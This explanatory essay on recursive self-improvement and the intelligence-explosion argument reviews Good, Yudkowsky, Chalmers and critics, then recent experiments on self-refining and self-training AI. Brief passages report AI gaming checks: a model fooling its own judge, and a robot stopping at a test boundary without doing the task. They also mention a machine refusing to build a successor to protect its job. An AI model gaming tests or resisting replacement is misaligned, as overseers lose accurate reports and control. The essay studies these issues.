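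Language still matters in this loop, because without some way to share ideas, a larger population would mostly rediscover the same things. But the loop doesn't require anyone to reflect on their own thinking. It may also apply more directly to machines than the rest of human history does. A new human researcher takes more than twenty years to raise and educate, while a company with spare computing hardware can start another copy of a trained model almost immediately.

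### Better methods, the same brain

Benzon briefly makes a similar distinction in *Recursive self-improvement is an incoherent idea* (2026). He thinks people used language to bootstrap themselves to more sophisticated ways of thinking, but never by examining their own source code. They did it by changing their methods, tools and schools. Learning to read changes a person's brain, but her children don't inherit the change and have to learn the alphabet themselves, just as pupils in Sumer had to learn their signs. The brain that each child starts with has stayed much the same in the few thousand years since people invented writing.

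AI developers face fewer of these limits. They can copy everything a trained model has learned, and change the network's design or the way it learns. If Yudkowsky is right that Engelbart's tools failed to speed up invention because they couldn't change the brain's hidden workings, AI researchers can at least try to improve the equivalent part of a machine, and they could include any successful change in every later copy. Machine improvement could therefore go much further than human improvement.

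But this also makes human history a worse guide to what will happen. It shows that people with roughly the same brains can achieve far more when they have better tools and more colleagues. It includes no case of a thinker redesigning its own mind, so we can't use it to judge how hard that is or whether the second redesign would be easier than the first.

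## Why might a machine that designs better machines cause an intelligence explosion?

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the argument for an intelligence explosion its best-known form. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. "There would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", he wrote, and people would never need to invent anything else. Muehlhauser (2012) reports in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about AI, that Good had already described the mechanism in 1959.

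### What the argument takes for granted

The first step in Good's argument requires a machine that can design something better than any person could, and better than itself. Defining the machine as one that beats people at everything, including design, doesn't guarantee this, because a better designer doesn't always produce a better design. Two engineers might both arrive at the best possible bridge, and the better engineer might just get there sooner.

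He also needs the new machine to be a better designer than the old one. Otherwise the process stops, as it would for the chess program whose successor was better only at chess. His definition compares the machine only with people, so it doesn't guarantee that design ability will rise along with general ability at every step. J. S. Hall makes a related point. If people can build an AI as intelligent as themselves, that AI could build another like itself, but it doesn't follow that either people or the AI could keep improving without limit.

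Finally, the gains must not shrink too fast. If each machine improves on the last by a smaller amount, the total improvement may stay small.

Good considered that the process might stop if a machine refused to design a better one for fear of losing its job, as happens in a science fiction story he mentioned. But he thought that even a selfish machine could gradually improve itself by adding new equipment. The mathematician John von Neumann, whom Yampolskiy quotes, thought that machines below a critical level of complexity could build only simpler machines, while those above it could build more complex ones, which could do the same in turn. If he was right, no improvement loop could begin until machines had reached that level.

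### Starting with a weaker machine

Good's machine is more intelligent than every person from the start. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) describes how a much weaker machine, called a "seed AI", might help to build itself. A seed AI is designed to understand, modify and recursively improve itself.

He thought such a machine would have an advantage over the human brain because evolution can't plan. The genetic code, for example, has 64 three-letter "words" but uses them to specify only 20 amino acids and a stop signal. Evolution can't give a redundant word a new meaning, because the change would damage almost everything the organism already builds with it. Similarly, the older parts of the brain evolved before people could reason deliberately, so they are poorly suited to it. A programmer, however, can change how a program stores dates and also change every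 part of the program that reads them. The designers of a seed AI could use whatever intelligence it had at each stage to help redesign the rest of it.

Yudkowsky didn't think self-improvement would let anyone avoid the problem of building an intelligent machine first. An AI with little intelligence would understand little of its own design. It would have to start by improving small parts of itself, using clear measures of performance that its programmers supplied. Recursive improvement would come later, once it understood how the parts worked together.

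AI developers have followed this plan only in part. Their agents improve code that has clear tests. But Yudkowsky expected people to design the parts of a mind deliberately, whereas a language model gets its billions of weights from training. Good came closer when he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". An AI can't easily plan a coordinated change to parts that nobody has identified, so it may lack some of the advantage Yudkowsky described. It can still improve the code that trains its successor, because people wrote that code and can read it.

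### What does a system get back from improving itself?

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky asked whether a machine that designs better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion, as Good had claimed. A system can use its intelligence to obtain more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, all of which might make it more intelligent. For Yudkowsky, the answer depended on how large this gain would be and whether the system could keep reinvesting it.

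He introduced the question with a nuclear reactor, but warned that he wasn't offering it as evidence about minds. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. Engineers use *k* for the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. The reaction grows if *k* is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. In the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes.

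The number of neutrons grew this slowly only because some of them came out late. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same *k*, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. So the speed of growth depends on the delay as well as the return. An AI that finds a better algorithm may be able to use it the same day, but one that designs a better chip has to wait for someone to manufacture it.

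Yudkowsky described three possible outcomes. In an "intelligence fizzle", each round of improvement adds much less than the one before. Suppose a system has to do ten times as much work to gain one more point of ability, so that 1,000 units of work bring it to 3 points. If those 3 points add 3 units to its next effort, 1,003 units of work bring it to only 3.0013 points, and further rounds make almost no difference.

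In an "intelligence combustion", returns are just large enough to keep growth going, as in the world economy. Growth speeds up gradually as AI systems do more of the work, and no single system contributes much of the total. In an "intelligence explosion", an AI gets large returns quickly, perhaps by rewriting its own software or obtaining much more hardware, and can then make further improvements that people could not.

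The historical evidence Yudkowsky collected is mixed. Chess programs' ratings rise steadily only if their computing power grows exponentially, which suggests diminishing returns. But better algorithms helped them much more. IBM's Deep Blue was rated about 2,700, while a later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached about 3,200 on a computer roughly a fifth as fast. The yearly number of scientific papers has been doubling about every 27 years, yet he doubted that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. Intel's research spending also grew exponentially, but the power of its chips grew faster.

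He concluded that no single law covers all these cases, so researchers should not pick the one that best fits their opinions and apply it to AI. He wanted them to model the causes instead. For chess, they would work out how much progress came from hardware and how much from the time programmers spent on algorithms.

Yudkowsky leaned towards expecting an intelligence explosion because an AI could use its discoveries to improve its own "brain", which humans have never been able to do. This shows that an AI would have more ways to improve than humans had, but not how well those ways would work.

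### From human-level AI to superintelligence

The philosopher David Chalmers broke the argument into steps so that critics would have to say which one they rejected. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument runs:

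1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++.

He used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Each step also has the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war or a decision not to create them.

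Chalmers gave two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a kind of machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce what it does. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it much faster. A critic could answer that evolution needed enormous luck, or a history too complicated to repeat. For this argument, Chalmers measured intelligence only by behaviour, so it doesn't matter whether the machine is conscious. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) also set consciousness aside, noting that chess programs already pursue goals without it.

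The second premise depends on how people create AI. Chalmers called a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Having children can produce human-level intelligence, but it isn't obviously extendible, because getting better at conceiving doesn't make the children more intelligent. Copying a brain has a similar problem, because a more exact copy isn't more intelligent. Machine learning looks much more promising, since developers can improve the learning procedure or run it longer. They have done both many times since 2010 and have built much better models, although this doesn't show that the method will keep working beyond the human level.

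The third premise is Good's argument again. Chalmers showed that it depends on what he called the proportionality thesis, the claim that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If one designer is 10 per cent more intelligent than another, the thesis implies that the best system the first can design is at least 10 per cent more intelligent than the best the second can design. Chalmers thought critics would do best to attack this thesis. When he replied to 26 commentaries in 2012, he was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on it.

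### Ten per cent, or half as much each time

The thesis matters because small differences between generations add up. Suppose the first machine has an ability of 100. In one series, each machine is 10 per cent better than the one before. In the other, which uses Chalmers's figures for diminishing returns, the gains are 10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5, and so on.

| Generation | Gain stays at 10 per cent | Gain halves each time |
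|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 |
| 3 | 133.1 | 118.4 |
| 5 | 161.1 | 120.6 |
| 10 | 259.4 | 121.3 |
| 49 | about 10,670 | 121.4 |

In the first series, ability after *n* generations is 100 × 1.1ⁿ, which passes 10,000 at the forty-ninth generation. Chalmers suggested, for illustration, that superintelligence might mean 100 times human intelligence. If it does, and the first machine is about as intelligent as a person, then 49 generations are enough, so the argument doesn't need improvement to go on forever.

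In the second series, every machine is better than the last and there is no final machine, yet ability never exceeds about 121.4. This limit comes from how quickly the gains shrink, not from a law of physics.

Ability can still grow without limit when each gain is smaller than the last. If each generation's gain were 10 per cent divided by the generation's number (10 per cent, 5 per cent, 3.3 per cent and so on), ability would eventually pass any number. But after a million generations it would be only about four times what it was at the start. So a critic only has to show that improvement becomes too slow to matter, even if it never stops.

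The table also leaves out time. 49 generations would take about four years at a month each, but nearly five centuries at ten years each. Chalmers distinguished an intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which faster machines design even faster ones in less and less time. Either could happen without the other. Suppose each machine were also twice as fast as the last, and the first step took two years. The next would take one year and the one after that six months, so in theory every later generation would arrive within four years of the start. Chalmers acknowledged that physics would prevent this from continuing indefinitely.

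Another problem is that the argument depends on how intelligence is measured. On a logarithmic scale, each gain of 10 per cent adds the same number of points, so the same machines' scores would no longer grow by a constant percentage. Chalmers accepted that the argument will fail on some scales even if it succeeds on others, so he restricted it to scales that fit what people ordinarily mean by intelligence. Sunehag's test measures how much work each system needs to achieve an improvement of a given size. This avoids part of the problem because researchers can measure work in hours of computing, but they still have to decide which improvements are the same size.

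### What could stop the process?

Chalmers divided the obstacles into three classes. One class, structural obstacles, affects the improvement process itself. Human intelligence might be close to the highest possible level, people might fall just short of being able to build something more intelligent than themselves, or returns might diminish, as they do in the second series.

Chalmers thought it unlikely that intelligence has a limit near the human level, since it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach it. He took diminishing returns more seriously but suspected that returns might even increase. His example was Turing, who was only somewhat more able than an average person but helped to design the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. This is weak evidence, because Turing built on the work of many other people, and one great success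 can't show whether the next would have been easier or harder. Chalmers's better answer is that machines that became only slightly more intelligent but far faster could still have some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

Correlation obstacles arise if the ability that improves isn't one that people care about. Machines might become much better at programming, for example, without becoming much better at science or diplomacy.

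In the remaining class, which Chalmers called manifestation obstacles, machines or people could continue the process but don't. A disaster or a shortage of energy or money might stop them. Governments might forbid the work, or AI systems might decide that building a successor wasn't in their interests, as the machine in Good's story did. Chalmers thought such motives were the most likely reason for the process to stop. But when he discussed the subject at the US military academy at West Point, the cadets and staff agreed that the US government would not prevent it, because another country might then get there first.

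### If intelligence isn't one thing

Chalmers's argument places people, mice and machines on a single scale of intelligence. Many researchers doubt that such a scale exists. A person may be excellent at algebra but hopeless at judging character, and a language model may have a mixture of strengths that no person has. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, writing for IEET, complained that Chalmers had refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++ in a talk. Chalmers's 2010 article does define them, but the definitions depend on the scale.

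Chalmers therefore also gave a version that doesn't mention intelligence. It needs some ability, *G*, that helps a system create others with more of the same ability. Programming is an obvious candidate. Let *G*(*x*) be how well a system *x* can program, and let *G′*(*x*) be the programming ability of the best programmer that *x* can create. The process can begin if, for people,

*G′*(people) > *G*(people),

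and it can continue if *G′* rises at least in proportion to *G*. If people score 100 and can build a programmer that scores 110, then that programmer can build one that scores at least 121.

A second ability, *H*, is the one people care about, such as skill in science. *H* can rise more slowly than *G*, as long as a large enough rise in *G* always brings some rise in *H*. The argument may not need even this condition, because a program that is bad at chemistry might still be able to build one that is good at it.

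An explosion in programming ability wouldn't require a general measure of intelligence, just as a rise in running speed doesn't require a general measure of fitness. This answers the objection that intelligence is not a single quantity, but it makes the conclusion depend on how closely different abilities are related, and only a few of them might explode.

### Does anything support the growth premises?

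The singularity hypothesis is the claim that the general intelligence of AI systems will grow at an accelerating rate through recursive self-improvement and cause a break in human history. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that this requires unusually fast growth over a long period, and that supporters haven't given enough evidence to expect it.

One of his reasons is that good ideas tend to become harder to find, as economists have found in many industries. An AI that is 10 per cent better at research may then face a problem that is 20 per cent harder. The usual reply is that there would also be many more AI researchers, since a company can copy a trained model. Whether that is enough depends on how quickly the problems get harder, which nobody knew when Good and Chalmers wrote.

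Bottlenecks are another reason an intelligence explosion might not happen. Suppose a project takes ten days of thinking and ten days of experiments. Even if an AI could do the thinking instantly, the experiments would still take ten days, so the project would go only twice as fast.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, studied this problem with a simulated researcher that has to choose which ideas to test. A more intelligent researcher is more likely to choose the best idea available instead of picking at random, but each test takes just as long. If *β* is the chance of choosing deliberately and *r* is the fraction of ideas that would work, the chance of choosing one that works is

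*β* + (1 − *β*)*r*.

Luuk set *β* at 0.1 for an ordinary researcher and 0.9 for a superintelligent one. If one idea in ten would work, the ordinary researcher succeeds 19 per cent of the time and the superintelligent one 91 per cent, so the superintelligent one progresses almost five times as fast. Its advantage grows as good ideas become rarer, but it can never be more than nine times as fast. In the simulation of physical experiments, it was 8.9 times as fast. Even a researcher that always chose the best idea needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, compared with 9.4 when tests took a hundredth as long, although the simulated problems also differed in how hard they were to search.

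The limit of nine follows from how Luuk defines intelligence. In the model, a more intelligent researcher can't invent a quicker test, run many tests at once or learn the answer from a simulation. Real researchers do all three. Yudkowsky made a similar point with his reactor analogy: an intelligent system would look for a way round whatever was slowing it down, whereas uranium bricks don't try to push out the rods that absorb their neutrons. But some tests can't be hurried, such as finding out whether a drug is safe after five years. Luuk accepts that the bottleneck is weaker in purely digital work, which includes much of AI research. AI researchers still have to wait, though, because they often can't tell whether an idea works until they have trained a large model with it.

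Thorstad also points to physical limits. Engineers can't make the parts of a chip smaller than atoms, and computing needs energy and gives off heat. Chalmers accepted that physics must end the process somewhere, but he saw little reason to think the human brain was close to that point. In the first series, machines would need only 49 generations of steady gains to become 100 times as capable, so a limit that took effect after the sixtieth generation would not prevent this.

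Thorstad's objections don't show that returns must fall too fast for an intelligence explosion. But his complaint about the lack of evidence seems fair, at least against the classic arguments. Good gave no evidence about returns, and Chalmers relied mainly on what seemed plausible. Yudkowsky looked at far more evidence and found it mixed.

### Can a mind become more intelligent by itself?

François Chollet, who also thinks human intelligence depends heavily on civilisation, made a more basic objection in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that a brain is only one part of an intelligent system, along with a body, an environment and a culture. Improving the brain alone would therefore help only until another part held the system back. He observed that people with exceptionally high IQs don't usually have an exceptional effect on the world. He also argued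 that science, which uses its discoveries to make more discoveries, had progressed at a roughly steady pace even though the number of scientists had grown exponentially.

Yudkowsky replied the same year. He argued that the environment can't explain the difference between people and chimpanzees, because a chimpanzee that grows up among people still doesn't learn physics. He thought that comparing people's IQs revealed little, because people's brains are so similar. A machine might differ from people by much more than they differ from one another. Scientific discoveries had not given scientists better brains, so science lacked the kind of feedback he was concerned with.

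Chollet's objection is strongest against the idea that one isolated machine could become superintelligent just by thinking, because it would soon need facts that it couldn't get that way. The objection is weaker against thousands of copies of a model that have learned from human books and can run experiments and share the results. AlphaZero's success at Go also shows that a machine can sometimes surpass people without studying any human games. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the program could get a reliable result from every game it played against itself. A machine studying an unfamiliar disease would have no such quick way to check its ideas.

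Yudkowsky is right that scientists have never been able to redesign themselves. But if research also slows down because the remaining problems are harder or the experiments take longer, better scientists might not speed it up as much as he expected.

### Which premises can researchers now test?

When Good wrote, no AI system could help design a better one. Researchers can now test several of the premises on real AI systems.

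Researchers can find out whether design ability rises with general ability by giving successive models the same research tasks and comparing the results with the models' scores in other fields. These comparisons would also show how closely gains in programming are tied to gains in science, which is the relation between *G* and *H*. To look for bottlenecks, researchers can record how much of a project's time is spent on thinking, on writing code and on waiting for experiments.

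Researchers can also test the proportionality thesis, though with more difficulty. They could give a more capable model and a less capable one the same computing budget and ask each to improve the training of a small model. They could then measure how much each improvement reduced the computing needed to reach a set level of performance. If the more capable model saved proportionately more, the thesis would hold over that range of capability. People would have to give both models the same amount of help, or none, because unequal help could explain the difference.

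Such experiments can't show that the thesis will hold for machines far more capable than today's, where the physical limits to intelligence lie, or whether governments will allow the process to continue.

Early results may also be hard to interpret. In both series in the table, generation 1 scores 110, but generation 2 scores 121 in one and 115.5 in the other. A test with an error of five or six points either way might not detect that difference. Researchers would need accurate measurements over several generations to tell whether improvement was continuing at 10 per cent or approaching a ceiling.

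## Can language models improve their reasoning by reflecting on it?

A language model writes its chain of thought as text, so it can reread its reasoning and look for mistakes, much as Clark thinks people examine a thought once they have put it into words. It can do this without access to the internal states that produced the text. Developers have also made the improvements last by training models on the models' own successful work, letting agents rewrite their own scaffolds, and putting agents in charge of training other models.

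| Method | What changes | What stays fixed | What supplies the feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revising an answer | The answer, and sometimes notes for the next attempt | Weights and scaffold | The model's own review, or a test |
| Training on successful reasoning | Weights | The training procedure | An answer key, tests or a proof checker |
| Rewriting the scaffold | The code around the model | Weights and the benchmark | Scores on a set of tasks |
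| Training another model | The other model's weights, and the data and code used to train it | The agents' own weights and the evaluation | The trained model's scores |

### Revising an answer

Suppose someone asks a model for a function that returns the second-largest number in a list, counting repeated numbers once. The model's first draft sorts the list and returns the second-to-last number. This works for 3, 7, 9, but for 3, 9, 9 it returns 9 instead of 3.

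In Self-Refine, introduced by Aman Madaan and colleagues in 2023, a model criticises its own draft and then rewrites it. It might find the problem with repeats, but it might also approve the code or change a line that was already right. Reflexion, introduced by Noah Shinn and colleagues the same year, can add a test. A program runs the function on 3, 9, 9 and reports that the result is wrong. The model writes a note, such as "remove repeats before sorting", and tries again with the note in its input. The new version reduces the list to 3, 9 and returns 3.

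The new function still fails on the list 5, 5, which has no second-largest number. The model will probably fix this only if a test includes such a list. It also loses the lesson unless something stores the note, so *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) classifies this kind of revision as local improvement.

Jie Huang and colleagues had models answer reasoning problems, review their answers and answer again, without telling them whether they had been right. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reports that the models did not reliably correct their mistakes and often did worse after revising. Reviewing can lower a score if, for example, a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, then corrects a quarter of its wrong answers but changes a tenth of its right answers to wrong ones, which leaves it with 77.

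### Training on successful reasoning

A model can keep what it learns if developers train it on reasoning that worked. In STaR, a method from 2022, Eric Zelikman and colleagues had a model write out its reasoning on problems with known answers. They discarded the attempts that ended in a wrong answer, trained the model on the rest, and repeated the process. The corrected function for finding the second-largest number could become one of thousands of such examples. After training, the model might remove repeats on its first attempt, without a test or note.

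Reinforcement learning on checkable problems extends this idea. The model attempts each problem many times, and training makes it more likely to produce attempts like those that passed. Nobody has to show it what good reasoning looks like. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, learned through this kind of training to stop partway through a solution and recheck earlier steps, which is a lasting change in how it works through problems. But the reward usually depends only on the answer, so an attempt that gets the right answer through luck or bad reasoning is rewarded as much as a sound one.

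Such models also complicate Huang's test because they do much of their checking before they answer. Asking them to review a finished answer would measure only whether another check catches errors that the earlier checking missed. A better test would compare a model that uses extra computation to check its work with one that uses the same amount to make new attempts.

Recent evidence suggests that models still judge their own work poorly. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model trained against its own judge. The judge approved 72 per cent of the model's answers at first and 94 per cent later, but a hidden answer key showed that only 20 per cent were correct throughout. Judges built from other families of models accepted many of the same mistakes, so a second opinion from a different model would not have fully solved the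 problem.

Scores on questions with checkable answers have risen sharply. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model's score on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science, rose from 38.8 per cent to the low nineties in two years. People with or working towards doctorates in the relevant fields score between 65 and 74 per cent. Models also got larger over this period, and developers improved their training in other ways, so the rise isn't all due to reinforcement learning.

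The gains may not carry over to work that is hard to check. Tan and colleagues compared six pairs of benchmarks, where one tested knowledge of a field and the other tested its practical work. Models scored 35 to 83 points lower on the practical ones. They also counted 55 improvement loops across 22 fields, 53 of them in fields where a program, a simulation or the reproduction of an earlier result could be used to check the work. They found no loops in history or philosophy, although models know a lot about both.

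### Rewriting the scaffold

An agent can also change the code that controls how it works. In STOP, Zelikman and colleagues began with an "improver", a short program that prompts a language model for better versions of another program, scores them and returns the best. They then applied the improver to its own code. In the running example, a revised improver might test every function on a list that contains duplicates before accepting it.

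Chen, Zhu and Zheng report that the revised improver did better than the original with GPT-4 as the underlying model, but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. This is what we would expect from von Neumann's idea of a critical level, though three models aren't enough to establish that one exists.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, from 2025, is a coding agent that makes modified copies of its own code. It tests the copies on programming tasks and keeps an archive of them, so a version with a mediocre score can still lead to a much better one. After 80 rounds, it solved 30.7 per cent of the tasks in a benchmark called Polyglot, up from 14.2 per cent. Getting better at programming should also make it better at modifying its own code. But the agent couldn't alter the procedure that decided what to change next, which people had written.

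*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made this procedure editable too. It also tested the system on tasks outside programming, where getting better at the task doesn't necessarily make an agent better at rewriting code. One task was to predict whether a conference would accept a research paper. Over 100 rounds, the system's accuracy rose from 0 to 71 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for a system designed by people. The starting score of zero is misleading because the first agent failed to give its answers in the required format. Another task was to write the scoring rule that a simulated robot learns from. The system's score rose from 0.060 to 0.372, while a version that couldn't change its improvement procedure reached only 0.213.

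These are typical results from five runs of each system, and individual runs varied a good deal. The model's weights, the tests and the rule for choosing which agent to modify stayed fixed. So *Hyperagents* doesn't claim to have shown improvement that speeds itself up.

A rising score can also be an illusion. Suppose an agent tries 99 changes, none of which makes any difference, and its test scores vary by chance. It adopts a change whenever the score beats the best so far. The first change has a one-in-two chance of beating the original, the second a one-in-three chance of beating both, and so on. The expected number of adopted changes is

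1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2.

The agent would appear to have made about four improvements while its ability stayed the same. Chen, Zhu and Zheng use this calculation to explain why researchers need a final test on tasks that were not used to choose the changes. Of the 90 studies they examined that described their own systems as recursively self-improving, 60 per cent reported such a test. In a random sample that people checked by hand, the figure was 45 per cent.

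### Training another model

In the deepest of these methods, agents do the work of a team training a language model. In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) had agents improve a language model with 30 billion weights for an Nvidia logic puzzle competition. In each round, eight agents edited the training data and code, launched training runs, fixed failures and tested the results. One agent provided a baseline, and the others explored different ideas. Another agent then read all the results and rewrote the instructions for the next round.

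Every round started from the same human-prepared model and code, so the agents inherited lessons from earlier rounds but not the models trained in them.

| Round | Internal test | Competition leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

In round 3, the agents raised the internal score to a record, partly by training the model heavily on equation puzzles, its weakest kind, but the leaderboard score barely changed. The supervising agent then told the others to look for changes that would raise the leaderboard score even if they lowered the internal one. The final model came eighth among roughly 4,000 entries, one point behind the best human entry at 0.87.

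Shi and colleagues regard the change of strategy as a discovery, because the system stopped relying on a measure that had become misleading. The troubleshooting is impressive, but people had already given the supervising agent a written rule to treat the leaderboard as authoritative and watch for gaps between the two scores. The agents also saw the leaderboard after each round, so the 0.86 isn't the fresh test needed to address the noise problem. The team ran the campaign only once. The campaign also wasn't designed to use the newly trained model as a researcher in the next round, so a better model didn't lead to better research.

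Results in other experiments have been uneven. In one case from *EvoMaster* (2026), an agent trained a model with 4 billion weights to answer GPQA questions. The first attempt scored zero. The agent identified the training format as the problem and changed it, which raised the score to 30.13 per cent, with a standard error of about 2 points. Guessing among the four options would score 25 per cent. *RSI Arena* (2026) gave ten agents 144 hours each to train the same model, with no person choosing the data or writing the training code. The agents had no instructions about safety, and three of the resulting models gave more harmful help than the original.

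Most such work concerns the later stages of training, because researchers can repeat those many times. The initial training on text costs too much to run repeatedly. *No Second Run* (2026) addressed this by breaking that stage into smaller steps that agents could repeat and improve.

### Could a system improve just by talking to itself?

All of these systems depend on tests or data that people supply. Tom Schaul of Google DeepMind argues in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024) that an agent in a closed system, which receives nothing new from outside, can master any ability if it meets three conditions. Its feedback must be informative and stay aligned with what an outside observer wants, its experience must be broad enough, and it must have enough memory and computing power.

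Schaul calls the process "Socratic learning" when the agent works entirely in language, so that its outputs can become its next inputs. Socrates similarly tried to refine knowledge through conversation rather than by collecting observations. Schaul asks readers to imagine a circle of philosophers who continue such a conversation for thousands of years.

His detailed example is an agent that does mathematics. It starts with a collection of unproved statements and a program that checks proofs, and it earns a point for each new proof that passes. It can also propose and prove smaller results of its own, then use them to attempt harder statements. Eventually it might prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, even though its initial data contained no proof. The rules and facts it started with may imply far more than anyone has worked out, and the agent can find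 those consequences by reasoning.

As Schaul acknowledges, the example avoids the main difficulty, because a proof checker gives reliable feedback indefinitely. Most uses of language have no known equivalent. People can say which answers they prefer, but then the system isn't closed. Developers can train a model to predict people's preferences and put it inside the system, but the agent may learn to exploit the model's mistakes.

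Schaul proposes having the agent play many "language games", such as debates or negotiations, each with its own scoring rule. A narrow game is easier to score accurately than language in general. A judge would decide which games were worth playing, if necessary after seeing what the agent had learned from them. This is easier than assessing every sentence, but someone still has to make sure that the judge favours useful games, and keeps doing so as the agent changes.

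If the feedback stays aligned, the argument is a strong reason to think that a model isn't limited to what people have already written. It applies best to subjects in which new answers follow from what the system already has. The philosophers couldn't, for example, find out whether a new drug damages the liver through conversation alone.

### Early plateaus

In practice, many improvement loops slow down within a few rounds. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe a system for reading heart recordings whose gains on outside benchmarks fell from 13.07 points to 3.01 and then 0.38. These gains shrank much faster than those in Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, where each gain was half the last. Another system did best after two rounds, and a third lowered its score on finance questions from 66.1 to 58.3. In a benchmark of agents that search for better training data, 78 per cent of the searches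 that continued past their best result ended on a worse one.

Some of these systems may have been approaching the highest score their model could reach. Others had bad feedback. In a 123-round robotics experiment, a robot had to reach an object, and the test counted it as successful once it entered an invisible sphere around the object. The robot learned to stop exactly at the sphere's edge. Its changes kept passing their tests, but it never completed the task. Schaul warns about this failure of alignment, which occurred here in a loop that used a simple physical test instead of a judge of language.

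Even a self-improvement loop that works may not be worth running. *The RSI Tax* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) compared self-improving agents with a simple one that kept a short set of notes. The simple agent matched or beat three of the more elaborate methods while using 66 to 71 per cent fewer tokens. In those three methods, checking the proposed changes, which provides the reliable feedback these loops need, accounted for 75 to 94 per cent of the cost of improvement.

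### Model collapse

Schaul's condition about coverage can also fail. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that when each generation of models trains on text from the previous one, the models can degrade, losing rare material first. This process is called model collapse.

Suppose one document in a thousand mentions a particular disease. A model learns this frequency correctly and writes a thousand documents to train its successor. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If that happens, the successor learns nothing about the disease, and neither does any later model that trains only on its predecessor's writing. Over many generations, rare material keeps disappearing this way, and the text becomes increasingly uniform.

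Developers can avoid this by keeping the original data. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that errors grew with each generation when new synthetic text replaced the old data, but stayed within a limit when researchers added it to all the earlier data. In that case, the disease remains in the training data even if the latest model omits it. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang cite a more pessimistic result by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues, in which even a small share of synthetic data could stop a model from improving as its training set grew. The two findings are compatible, since a model's errors can stay within a limit without going away.

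Checking the synthetic data helps too. STaR and reinforcement learning train only on the model's attempts that pass the check, or at least favour them. This keeps out many errors but doesn't guarantee variety. If a model can solve list problems but not graph problems, its successful attempts will all be about lists, and training on them may teach it nothing about graphs. To keep the data varied, developers have to keep supplying problems that the model can solve only sometimes, or find a way for the model to invent them.

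### Has any system improved its method of improving?

In September 2026, a group in China published *The Last AI Built by Humans*, which grades how far self-improving systems have come, from Level 1 to Level 5. According to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, people do most of the development at the lower levels. At higher levels, systems become better at finding their own weaknesses and deciding how to address them, until they can also improve how they do this.

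Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, told Live Science that the idea of an AI "generating better and better AIs" by itself was nonsense. He pointed out that evolutionary computation and reinforcement learning have improved systems through feedback for decades. He argued that real recursive self-improvement would require a system to improve its own training and hardware and to test the results exhaustively in the real world.

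His demand for better hardware seems too strong, since a system could become much better at improving its software without new computers. A-Evolve-Training also shows that agents can do some of the work of improving a model's training. His point about testing is harder to answer, because the robot passed its tests without learning its task, and the model that trained against its own judge became more persuasive without becoming more accurate.

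Researchers can test whether an improver has improved by giving the old and new improvers identical copies of a system and the same budget, then comparing the results. If the copies weren't identical, the new improver might look better only because its system was easier to improve. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found 26 studies that claimed to have a better improver. Only four had made this comparison, although most of the others had made a related one.

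The clearest positive result comes from Tan and colleagues' MetaRSI system. Its original improver raised a system's score by 4.9 points, and its updated improver raised an identical copy's score by 7.2. Two other studies also favoured the later improver, while STOP's result depended on the model. One of those two studies used AI judges for its main results and found no gain on two benchmarks that a program could score. In a further experiment, the final score was 0.780 with an improver that an AI had discovered and 0.782 with one that people had designed, too close to show a difference.

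In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues took improvers that had developed on paper review and robotics and used them, without further changes, to build agents that grade mathematics. These improvers produced much better graders than the original improver did in the same number of rounds. Chen, Zhu and Zheng didn't consider this a clean comparison, because the experiment had transferred the rest of the agent along with the improver. The November 2026 version of the paper reports a test that separated the two and found that the improver accounted for nearly all the benefit.

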